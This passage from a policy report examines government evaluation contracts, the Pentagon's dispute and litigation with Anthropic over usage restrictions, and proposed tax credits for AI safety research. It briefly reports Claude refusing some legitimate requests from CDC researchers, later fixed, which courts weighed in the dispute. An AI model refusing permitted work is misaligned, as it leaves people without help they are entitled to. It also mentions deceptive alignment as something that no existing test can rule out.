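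Even in defence, the winners and prices are public, though not always in one place. One website's copy of DARPA's award notice for SABER (2026) gives a price of $4,699,075, which matches Lockheed Martin's contract, but leaves the winner's name blank. Another website's copy of DARPA's notice for a second SABER award (2026) names BAE Systems. Readers who rely on such copies can wrongly conclude that the government withheld a name when the website left it out by mistake.

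### A small group of suppliers

Some organisations work with public bodies in more than one of these jurisdictions. SecureBio builds biological tests for the European Commission and is one of US CAISI's five suppliers. SaferAI works on the Commission's weapons lot and reviewed AISI's methods. Deloitte's British firm writes chemistry questions for AISI, and its American consulting firm has an agreement with NIST.

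This overlap has benefits for governments, because a supplier that has already tested a model for one government can work faster for another, and similar tests make results easier to compare. But if SecureBio overlooked a way for AI to help with a biological attack, officials in Brussels and Washington might both miss it, and each might mistake the other's agreement for independent confirmation.

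The shortage of suppliers is worse in some fields than in others. Eighteen organisations wanted AISI's cyber and autonomy contract, but only three bid to write chemistry questions. Few people have both the expertise to judge advice on dangerous chemicals and experience of testing language models. Governments could attract more bidders by offering smaller lots and simpler forms. SamuelK advised organisations with fewer than 15 people to find a partner before bidding for an EU contract, which suggests that the paperwork takes a lot of work.

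Suppliers may also work for the companies whose models they test. Signature Science sells its services to government and industry, and its experts help AI developers look for weaknesses in their models (Signature Science, 2025). This work gives the experts useful practice, but it also gives the company a reason to avoid offending a client. Its staff might also bring knowledge of a private government test to a project for a developer.

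Buyers check for conflicts of interest but publish little about what they find. DSIT recorded that it had assessed conflicts before the awards to Mila and the National Physical Laboratory, but its notices include neither assessment. In June 2026 the AI Office asked experts to help it write independence requirements for evaluators that developers hire. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) did not cover the experts whom the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations, because the AI Act deals with them separately. A government could at least require its suppliers to list the AI developers they work for, and bar anyone who has seen a private test from working for those developers for a year or two.

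### Effects on decisions

None of these award notices or company announcements reports that a contracted test led a regulator to restrict a model or a developer to change one. This is weak evidence that the tests had no effect, because notices appear around the time a contract is signed, before there are any results, and suppliers may need the government's permission to discuss their findings. DSIT's second contract with Pattern Labs, for example, covered tests and advice on using them, but the record does not show whether AISI acted on the advice.

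The clearest ways for tests to affect decisions are still in the future. The Commission can use its contractors' work when it enforces the AI Act. In the US, NIST has announced an agreement for US CAISI to support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI through the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency. A developer could then lose sales because of a poor result, although US CAISI may carry out those tests with its own staff rather than contractors.

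Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect. A year after each contract ended, the buyer could report, without revealing any of the test questions, whether it had used the test, on how many models, and whether anyone had changed a decision as a result.

### Answers to the five questions

1. Does the legislature vote the amount regularly? Only as part of larger totals. Legislatures in Brussels, London and Washington approve the budgets every year, and officials decide how much to spend on these contracts.
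2. Does the funder name the recipients? Usually. British and American notices name the main suppliers, but subcontractors, and researchers paid through an intermediary, can be missing. Public announcements identify the lead contractor for only two of the Commission's six lots.
3. Does it publish the terms? In part. The tasks and the price are often public, and sometimes the selection criteria. NIST's notice gives a shared ceiling and not what each supplier earns.
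4. Does anyone publish the results? Seldom. The *International AI Safety Report* is public because publication was its purpose. The Commission's new tests will stay private, and the buyers have made no general promise to publish what the tests find.
5. Does a cancellation or refusal leave a public record? In part. British notices often give the number of bids, though not the losers' names, and DSIT recorded the changes to Pattern Labs' first contract. The notices don't show whether a buyer rejected a finished test or ignored its results.

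## The Pentagon's agreements with AI developers: purchases that set terms of use

A government can influence AI safety as a customer, by requiring a developer to test a model, explain how it works or permit certain uses. The developer then has to decide whether the sale is worth accepting those terms. In 2025 the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, signed large agreements with four AI developers. The agreements are for buying AI systems for military work and do not fund safety research as such, but the Pentagon's terms can strengthen or weaken a developer's safeguards. In 2026 a dispute over those terms led to two lawsuits.

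### Four agreements with a $200 million ceiling

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office made the first agreement, with OpenAI, in June 2025. Agreements with Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI followed in July. Each is worth up to $200 million, and the stated purpose is to develop ways of using AI agents in the Pentagon's work. The office did not specify which military or administrative tasks it had in mind, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*.

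A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement. The Pentagon could order a $10 million prototype from one of these companies, decide against a second, and owe nothing more. The four ceilings add up to $800 million, but the Pentagon would spend that much only if it took up every option.

Spending can fall far below an agreement's ceiling. In an older deal, the Army awarded Microsoft up to $21.9 billion over ten years for augmented-reality headsets, but scaled the programme back after technical problems. By April 2025 the Army had committed about $1.4 billion, or 6% of the original ceiling, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

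Part of Anthropic's agreement comes close to safety research. Anthropic said it would work with defence experts to anticipate and reduce hostile uses of AI, as well as build prototypes adapted to Pentagon data. It gave no separate amount for the work on hostile uses. The full $800 million is about 22 times the size of Britain's Alignment Project, but most of it is probably for something other than safety research.

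Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told the news site DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had made the awards faster than proper testing and risk assessment normally allow. She added that the Pentagon had recently halved its office for operational testing. Later evidence about Claude, Anthropic's language model, is somewhat more reassuring. The Pentagon and cloud providers test each new version before approving it for military use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order gives little detail about how demanding those tests are.

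### What Congress and the public learn

Anthropic's award is a two-year other transaction agreement for prototypes. The ordinary procurement rules don't apply to such agreements, so the two sides negotiate terms starting from what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper".

These exemptions help the Pentagon attract companies that would otherwise avoid its paperwork, and they can save time. The Space Force expected to take five months to choose suppliers for one missile-warning project, but finished two or three months sooner. But *Defense Primer*, written for Congress by Carpenter and Neenan (2024), explains that the exemptions also remove rules meant to promote transparency, accountability and competition. Pentagon officials evidently see the drawbacks too. Of 18 weapons projects that GAO examined, they planned to switch ten to standard contracts for production, partly because these give officials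 a better view of a contractor's costs.

By law, a prototype agreement must meet at least one of four conditions, such as involving a company that doesn't usually work for the Pentagon. AI developers probably meet this condition easily, since GAO classes even Microsoft as "nontraditional" in its list of large recipients. If the Pentagon held a competition for the prototype and the prototype succeeds, officials can order production from the same company without a new competition, so a small first agreement can lead to a much larger one.

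Pentagon spending commitments under these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024. In March 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made them the default for certain software purchases. GovWin IQ's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025) found no real increase by December 2025, though Pentagon award data take 90 days to appear.

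The Pentagon must report to Congress every year on its use of prototype agreements, and it enters individual awards in a federal procurement database. GAO found serious errors in the report for fiscal 2023. The Pentagon listed 48 standard production contracts that had followed prototypes, but only seven were standard production contracts. Officials had left a field out of the data-collection form and restored it the following year.

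Awards are even harder to follow when they go through a consortium, a group of companies and universities with a managing organisation. GAO checked 2,431 records of such awards for fiscal 2023 and 2024 and found that 395, or 16%, named the managing organisation as the vendor instead of the member doing the work. The Pentagon's inspector general has also found that officials sometimes broke the rules when making these awards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Neither problem affects a direct award like Anthropic's.

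For AI safety, the more important gap is that the reports don't cover terms of use. The reporting that GAO describes concerns money, vendors and whether prototypes reach production. A member of Congress could read all of it without learning, for example, whether a developer had barred the military from using its model for surveillance.

### The argument over "any lawful use"

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These restrictions existed only in the contract terms. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce them.

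In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

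Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, given the consequences of a mistake. Anthropic's concern about surveillance was that the law had not kept up with AI. An agency may lawfully hold many separate records about a person, for instance, and a promise to obey the law would not prevent it from using a model to cheaply combine such records into detailed profiles of millions of people.

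The Pentagon held that elected officials and the law should decide how the military uses its tools, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. That arrangement would work poorly during a battle. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, argues that a company may criticise the government or refuse its business, but that the military needs certainty from a supplier on which its missions depend (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

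Both positions are reasonable in a dispute between a buyer and a seller, which the Pentagon would usually settle by buying from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the military's work to another supplier.

### The ultimatum and the ban

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The two threats conflicted, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

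Some members of Congress objected before the deadline. They wanted Hegseth to postpone it and work with them on clear rules, according to Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026).

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. On 3 March he formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Within days the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

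One of the two laws required Hegseth to notify congressional committees and to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. His letters to the committees did not describe any alternatives he had considered. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes him as telling lawmakers that the decision rested "in part on a risk analysis". The Pentagon's whole written rationale was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced the decision.

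Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon for classified work. On 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use" (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*).

### Two laws and two rulings

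Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts and won in one. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had misused a procurement law about the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a military system.

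Lin's reading of the evidence on sabotage is hard to dispute. Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic can't reach a model once the military has installed it. The government later argued instead that a future version might contain something harmful. Officials who feared sabotage would also have been unlikely to pursue a deal with Anthropic or discuss new models with it. Yet Michael emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April the government was discussing Anthropic's new cybersecurity model, Mythos, with the company.

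Lin's ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic. She wrote that the department was free to choose its supplier and could lawfully end its contracts. She objected to measures that went far beyond that.

The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the law doesn't require a hostile motive. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority thought the way Anthropic trained Claude could limit military operations even if the company never touched an installed model. The majority also decided that the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedure beforehand hadn't affected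 the result.

According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied partly on two incidents: Claude had refused some requests from researchers at a government agency, and Anthropic had allegedly objected to a planned military operation. Both look less serious in Lin's account. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic fixed the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation. Still, a commander might reasonably worry about a model that sometimes refuses instructions, whatever its developer's motives. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the 2018 law required malicious intent, as the older one does.

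The courts also disagreed about why the government acted, which matters more for future purchases. Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. The D.C. Circuit majority found that it excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. If the majority is right and its ruling stands, the Pentagon can respond to such a refusal by making its other contractors remove the company's products from their military work. That puts much more pressure on a company than the Pentagon switching to another supplier.

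### Where the dispute stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse expects it to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

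For now, Lin's permanent injunction blocks the designation under the older law and the orders agencies issued to carry out the president's ban. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. Military contractors must remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing, but the Pentagon has reason to send more such instructions now that it has won.

The Pentagon had meanwhile planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war activities. He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). His description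 of the terms is much broader than the two restrictions in Lin's order.

### Which terms are public

Outsiders can't easily check Michael's description, because they know about many of these terms only from one side's account.

| Term | How the public knows about it |
|---|---|
| Ceilings and general purpose of the 2025 agreements | Pentagon announcement |
| "Any lawful use" in all contracts for AI services | Hegseth's published memorandum of January 2026 |
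| Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Company statements, and later the court record |
| OpenAI's bans on mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons | OpenAI's statements |
| The Pentagon's late offer to Anthropic on surveillance and autonomy | An unnamed source |
| "Lawful operational use" in the May 2026 agreements | Pentagon statement |

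OpenAI's terms are the most puzzling because they sound like the restrictions for which the Pentagon had just banned Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February that the Pentagon had accepted a ban on domestic mass surveillance and a requirement of human responsibility for the use of force. In July OpenAI repeated that its Pentagon contracts bar the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

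The wording may explain this. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) points out that the phrase "human responsibility" is close to existing Pentagon policy and does not ban fully autonomous weapons. Its unnamed source said the Pentagon had offered Anthropic some of the language it wanted, but Anthropic feared the department could set the limits aside when it thought this necessary. In a leaked memorandum, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", but this is weak evidence because he was a competitor involved in a dispute. Without the full contracts, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI won real limits or accepted terms that only restate the law.

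The lawsuit made far more information public than normal reporting did. The government had to file the emails between Amodei and Michael, the four-page memorandum and the letters to Congress. If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms, most of this would probably have stayed private.

### Rules for civilian purchases

Civilian agencies attach different conditions. In December 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04, which carries out an earlier order from President Trump against "woke AI". The memo requires agencies to include two principles in new contracts for large language models. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers.

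The Department of Energy turned the memorandum into a contract clause dated April 2026. Its instructions to staff, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Department of Energy, 2026), make compliance a condition of eligibility and payment, and a breach can end the contract. New contracts must include the clause, which also binds subcontractors. Officials should add it to existing contracts where practicable, and no later than when they extend those contracts.

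Vendors must give the department basic documentation on each model and notice of updates. The department also expects independent tests. In one type of test, testers ask a model two versions of a question that differ in a single detail, such as the political party of the person described, and compare the answers. Testers should also check whether the model's behaviour changes over time.

The principles overlap only partly with AI safety. A model that indicates when it is uncertain is safer to rely on, but political neutrality has little to do with preventing serious harm. The department's other requirements are more closely related to safety. A system must pass tests for accuracy, security weaknesses and reliability under difficult conditions before it is used, and the contractor must protect it against manipulation.

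These rules would not have settled the Pentagon's dispute, because national security systems are exempt. For now, the department has also left out its management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run its national laboratories. Ordinary office software with built-in AI may be exempt too. The clause therefore does not cover many of the areas where a failure could do the most damage.

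### Have buyers changed what developers do?

The best evidence is of buyers getting developers to loosen restrictions. Anthropic gave the Pentagon a more permissive usage policy than it gives commercial customers, then offered to drop most of the remaining limits. It also built separate models, called Claude Gov, for national security work. Commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, while Claude Gov's monitor only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see.

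Looser restrictions don't always make a product less safe. When Anthropic changed what Claude would do for the Centers for Disease Control, it removed an obstacle for public health researchers, who have good reasons to ask about dangerous germs. Claude Gov's weaker safeguards don't affect ordinary users, because it is a separate product. That separation would also limit the benefit of any stronger safeguards the Pentagon demanded.

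OpenAI's change of policy is harder to attribute to a buyer, because the company dropped its ban on military uses in 2024, the year before its $200 million agreement. The prospect of defence sales may have influenced the decision, but the terms of that agreement can't have.

There is less evidence that purchases lead to stronger safeguards. OpenAI says its February deal has more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified AI. Its models run only on cloud networks, where it is easier to cut them off if something goes wrong, and staff with security clearances work alongside the military. If that is accurate, the sale did produce new safeguards, but OpenAI describes them as its own conditions, not the Pentagon's demands. The Department of Energy's clause does impose requirements on developers, but the department's instructions came out only in May and include no report of any change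 to a model.

Anthropic has kept its two restrictions through nine months of pressure. It told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Lin's orders protected it from much of that loss, and in November its shares began trading, valuing the company at almost $2 trillion. A smaller developer that depended on military sales would have found it much harder to refuse.

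Seventeen former national security officials, from administrations of both parties, have warned the D.C. Circuit that its ruling will discourage developers from setting any safeguards (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). That is a prediction, and OpenAI's stated limits suggest that developers can still negotiate some. But the next company to consider a restriction will know what happened to Anthropic, and if the company decides against it, the public may never learn of that decision.

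Congress could settle the underlying question by passing laws on surveillance and autonomous weapons that apply to every supplier. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. The Congressional Research Service set out several options for lawmakers in July, MeriTalk reported.

### Answers to the five questions

1. Does the legislature vote the amount regularly? Only as part of a larger total. Congress votes the defence budget every year, and Pentagon officials decide how much to spend under each agreement.
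2. Does the funder name the recipients? Yes, for the AI developers. For awards made through a consortium, the database sometimes names only the manager.
3. Does it publish the terms? Mostly not. The ceilings and general purposes are public, as is the Department of Energy's standard clause. The Pentagon's limits on use are known mainly from company statements, leaks and court records.
4. Does anyone publish the results? Very little. The Pentagon said in May that more than 1.3 million of its staff had used GenAI.mil and that it had cut many tasks from months to days, but it gave no independent evidence. GAO found that the Pentagon can't reliably track which prototypes lead to production.
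5. Does a cancellation or refusal leave a public record? In Anthropic's case it left a very full one, because the president announced the ban on social media and the company sued. A developer that gave up a safeguard during private negotiations might leave no record at all.

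## Tax credits for safety research

With a tax credit, the company decides what the money is for, whereas officials decide when NSF awards a grant or the Pentagon buys an AI system. The government finds out what the research was when the company files its tax return. Two American proposals would use credits to encourage AI developers to do more safety research. Congress has adopted neither, but general tax relief for research already covers much of AI companies' work.

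### Relief that companies already receive

US tax law subsidises research in two main ways. A company can deduct the cost from its taxable income at once instead of spreading it over several years, and it can claim a credit against the tax itself. At the 21% corporate tax rate, a $1 million deduction saves a company $210,000, while a $1 million credit saves it the full $1 million.

Congress restored the immediate deduction in July 2025. PwC's *Section 174A restores optionality to tax treatment of US research activities* (2025) explains that the deduction covers research done in the US, including software development, in tax years that began after 31 December 2024. Companies must still spread the cost of foreign research over 15 years.

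Companies can choose between two main versions of the credit. The regular credit is nominally 20% of research spending above a base amount. The base can't be less than half of the current year's spending, and that minimum applies to nearly every company. At that minimum, a company that spends $100 million receives 20% of $50 million, or $10 million, the same as it would from a flat 10% credit. The alternative is 14% of spending above half the average of the previous three years. Extra research this year raises that average for the next three years and reduces the later credits, so the effective rate is about 8%. Congress meant both versions to reward additional research, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) concludes that the attempt failed and that the credit is no better targeted than a flat one.

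The credit applies to researchers' wages, materials, the running costs of research facilities and part of the cost of contract research. It generally excludes equipment and buildings, probably including the chips a developer buys for its own data centres. Neither form of relief depends on whether the research makes AI safer. A company can claim the same credit for an engineer who stops a model from helping with cyberattacks as for one who makes it better at programming.

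Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation expects the credit to cost $188.9 billion over fiscal years 2025 to 2029, and the immediate deduction another $104.1 billion. In 2025 the two together cost $74 billion, more than any other corporate tax break, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *7 key charts on tax breaks*. If a thousandth of that supported AI safety research, it would be $74 million, almost seven times the first round of NSF's programme. Nobody outside the tax authorities can work out the real share, because the published totals don't separate AI from other research.

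Neither the US nor the UK appears to have a tax credit specifically for AI safety. Besides its main versions, the American research credit has two smaller branches, one for basic research at universities and one for energy research. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked forecasters whether, by 2029, either country will enact tax incentives for companies whose models pass an independent security audit. In its background note, the initiative said it had found no such legislation beyond the proposal stage. One bill listed by the American Action Forum includes a 50% credit for training employees in cybersecurity, which might make companies safer but would not pay for research. Many other countries also subsidise research in general through their tax systems, but none has a well-known credit reserved for AI safety.

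### A 25% credit for frontier developers

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a technology policy advocacy group, proposed such a credit in March 2025. Its case rested largely on OpenAI's conduct. The company disbanded its team for controlling superhuman AI less than a year after promising the team a fifth of its computing power. In 2024 it reportedly hurried the safety tests of GPT-4o, and a later internal analysis found that the model was more persuasive than the company's standards allowed.

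*AI Security Tax Incentive*, a two-page memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25% tax credit for spending in eight areas: governance, security, safety (mainly robustness and fail-safe mechanisms), bias and fairness, alignment, transparency, data privacy, and collaboration between people and AI. To qualify, a company would have to spend more in these areas than it did the previous year, publish its findings (though it could withhold details for security reasons), and maintain a public policy on how it assesses and handles the risks of its models.

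The last condition would change little at the largest developers. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, a longer explanation of the proposal, Haykel notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have such policies. Haykel adds that a policy should state in advance what the developer will do if a model crosses a threshold for dangerous capabilities.

The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run the scheme and could consult technical agencies such as NIST on definitions. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it. ARI describes it as a complement to existing tax relief for research, but the memo leaves open whether a company could claim both for the same researcher's salary. If so, the combined subsidy would be about a third of the cost.

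Haykel limits the credit to developers of frontier models. Universities and non-profit groups would get nothing from it directly, and they usually have no income tax to reduce. A developer making a loss might not benefit either. The existing credit can offset only about three-quarters of a large company's income tax, and companies carry the unused part forward for up to 20 years. Haykel suggests making the new credit refundable, so the government pays cash, or transferable, so a developer can sell it to a profitable company. A buyer would want a discount. If a developer sold a $10 million credit for $9 million, taxpayers would give up $10 million, and $1 million of it would go to a company that had done no safety research.

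ARI chose a tax incentive partly because it might pass. Axios reported that the group would press Republicans to include the credit in that year's reconciliation package, a large budget bill, at a time when the party had almost no interest in new rules on AI. The bill became law on 4 July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law*. The law seems to have left out ARI's credit, since the agency's account of the research credits in force seven months later includes none for AI safety. AI companies still gained from the law, because it restored the immediate deduction for research of every kind.

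### Credits for customers and penalties for failures

In 2025, Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel, two law professors at the University of Alabama, proposed a broader scheme in *Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future*. It would combine a tax credit for safety research with credits for customers who buy safe AI and rising tax penalties for companies that break safety standards. The penalties would fund public safety research.

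The research credit would cover alignment, testing against hostile inputs, interpretability and training staff in secure design. It is modeled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for developing treatments for rare diseases. The drug credit is now 25% of the cost of the clinical tests that regulators require, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Tax Expenditures Fiscal Year 2027*. Regulators have approved hundreds of these drugs since the Act passed. The Act also gave successful companies seven years of exclusive sales, so the approvals can't be attributed to the tax credit alone.

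The leading AI developers already have plenty of money, as large drug companies did, but Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, argues that a credit can still influence how they divide it. He points out that OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI got only 1% to 2% of the company's computing power after being promised 20%. A credit could affect a manager's choice between two uses for the next group of engineers without matching the developer's whole budget. With a 25% credit, a $1 million safety project would compete with other projects as if it cost $750,000. That might be enough for a project the manager was already inclined to approve, but probably not for one with no prospect of a commercial return.

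The customer credit works more like tax relief for efficient refrigerators or electric cars. An independent body would certify AI services that meet safety standards, and a business that bought one might get back 10% of the price. Arbel would base certification on properties such as resistance to hostile inputs and safeguards against misuse, and update the criteria once or twice a year. Foreign developers who wanted American customers would have a reason to meet the standard too.

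An advantage of this approach is that it rewards safe products rather than spending recorded in a company's accounts. But it depends on tests good enough to certify a model. Arbel also wants to certify "resistance to deceptive alignment", meaning that a model does not merely appear to share its developer's aims, and no existing test can establish this with confidence. The approach could also cost far more than a research credit. If customers spent $10 billion on certified services, a 10% credit would cost $1 billion, and much of it would go to businesses that would have bought those services anyway.

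The penalties would include tax surcharges for preventable harm, such as damage to critical infrastructure, and repayment of earlier tax benefits by developers whose systems later failed badly. The revenue would fund independent research and better safety tests, which Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron who reviewed the draft, describes as turning "punishment into progress". A laboratory could not rely on this revenue, because it would arrive only after failures and there would be little of it if the rest of the scheme worked. Companies that risked losing past credits would also have a reason to keep quiet about smaller accidents.

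The proposal has since appeared in a law journal but has not been enacted. A summary of *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026), apparently the final version of the proposal, lists three mechanisms instead of four. The list no longer includes separate penalties for breaking standards, and tax benefits recovered from unsafe developers would fund public research. These changes fit Arbel's argument in *Catalytic Regulation* that rewards are more realistic than mandates while policymakers in Washington see AI as a race with China.

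### The price of an extra dollar of research

The cost of a credit depends heavily on which spending it covers. Suppose a developer raises its safety spending from $100 million to $140 million. A 25% credit on the total costs the government $35 million, but a 25% credit on only the increase costs $10 million. If the credit caused the whole increase, the government pays 87.5 cents for each extra dollar of research when the credit covers total spending, and 25 cents when it covers only the increase.

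Now suppose that half the increase is existing work that the developer has relabelled as safety research. For example, a team that improves how a chatbot follows instructions might have been moved in the accounts from product development to alignment. The government pays the same credit but gets only $20 million of additional research, so each extra dollar of research costs the government twice as much, either $1.75 or 50 cents. At $1.75, the government would spend less by funding the research entirely itself.

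ARI's formula combines the two designs. A developer qualifies only if its spending has grown, but Haykel then applies the 25% to all qualifying spending, not just the growth. The developer in the example would receive the full $35 million, about as much as Britain's entire Alignment Project.

The benefit is much smaller in Haykel's own example. An imaginary developer, Matrix, has $1 billion of income and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Haykel exempts $10 million of its income from tax, an amount equal to 25% of the research spending. At a 21% tax rate, the exemption saves Matrix $2.1 million, or about 5% of what it spent. A true 25% credit would save it $10 million. Haykel proposes a credit in the memo, so the exemption is probably a slip or a simplification, but a bill would have to specify whether the benefit is a credit or an exemption.

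| Design | Cost to the government | Cost per extra dollar if all $40 million is new | Cost per extra dollar if half is relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% credit on all safety spending, if it has grown (ARI's memo) | $35 million | 87.5 cents | $1.75 |
| 25% credit on the increase only | $10 million | 25 cents | 50 cents |
| Tax exemption equal to 25% of all safety spending (Haykel's illustration) | $7.35 million | About 18 cents | About 37 cents |

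ARI intended the growth condition to stop companies from collecting the credit for research they already do, but it would do this poorly. A developer that spent $100 million two years in a row would get nothing, but one that added a dollar in the second year would get $25 million. If it kept adding a dollar every year, it could collect about $250 million over the credit's ten-year life for a total of $55 in additional research. Inflation and pay rises would push most developers' spending over the threshold even if they didn't choose to do more research. A company could also qualify by relabelling a small project as safety research each year.

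The condition would penalize a company whose spending fluctuates. If a company spent $140 million on a large safety experiment one year and $130 million the next, it would lose the entire credit in the second year, even though it was still spending far more than before the experiment.

A credit on only the increase in spending is much cheaper, but it gives companies little incentive if the base is the previous year's spending. An extra dollar this year earns a company 25 cents now but raises next year's base by a dollar, which takes 25 cents off next year's credit if its safety spending is still growing. The company gains little except the use of the money for a year. Congress could avoid this by fixing the base at, say, a company's average safety spending in the three years before the credit began. Developers would then have to apply a new definition of safety research to old accounts, and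 they would have an incentive to find as little of it as possible. Congress could limit this by requiring companies to use the same definition for the old and new years and having an auditor check both.

These figures assume that the company would otherwise have kept its spending at $100 million. If it had already planned to spend $140 million, the government would pay $10 million or $35 million for no additional research. General research credits do seem to increase research, though estimates of how much vary widely, and nobody has tested a credit restricted to AI safety.

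Nothing in ARI's proposal would stop a developer from spending a $35 million tax saving on a more capable model. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, 2023) models a related problem, in which developers compete and a subsidy makes one of them stronger. In the model, supporting a developer that cared much more about safety than its rivals often made the outcome safer, but supporting one that cared only somewhat more could often do harm. This applies only loosely to a safety credit, which lowers the cost of safety work rather than of AI development in general. But the more of the credit that goes to research a company would have done anyway, the more it resembles a general subsidy.

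### Is it safety research?

Any tax relief with a narrow purpose may lead companies to relabel other work to qualify, and AI safety is an unusually hard purpose to define. The hardest work to classify, training from human feedback and interpretability, together made up 63% of the company safety papers that Delaney and colleagues counted.

Training a model on human feedback often makes it both safer and more useful. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, which might be a refusal to help make a nerve agent or a spreadsheet formula that works. Suppose the training costs $20 million and a tenth of the comparisons concern dangerous requests. The company could claim a 25% credit on the whole amount, worth $5 million, or on a tenth of it, worth $500,000.

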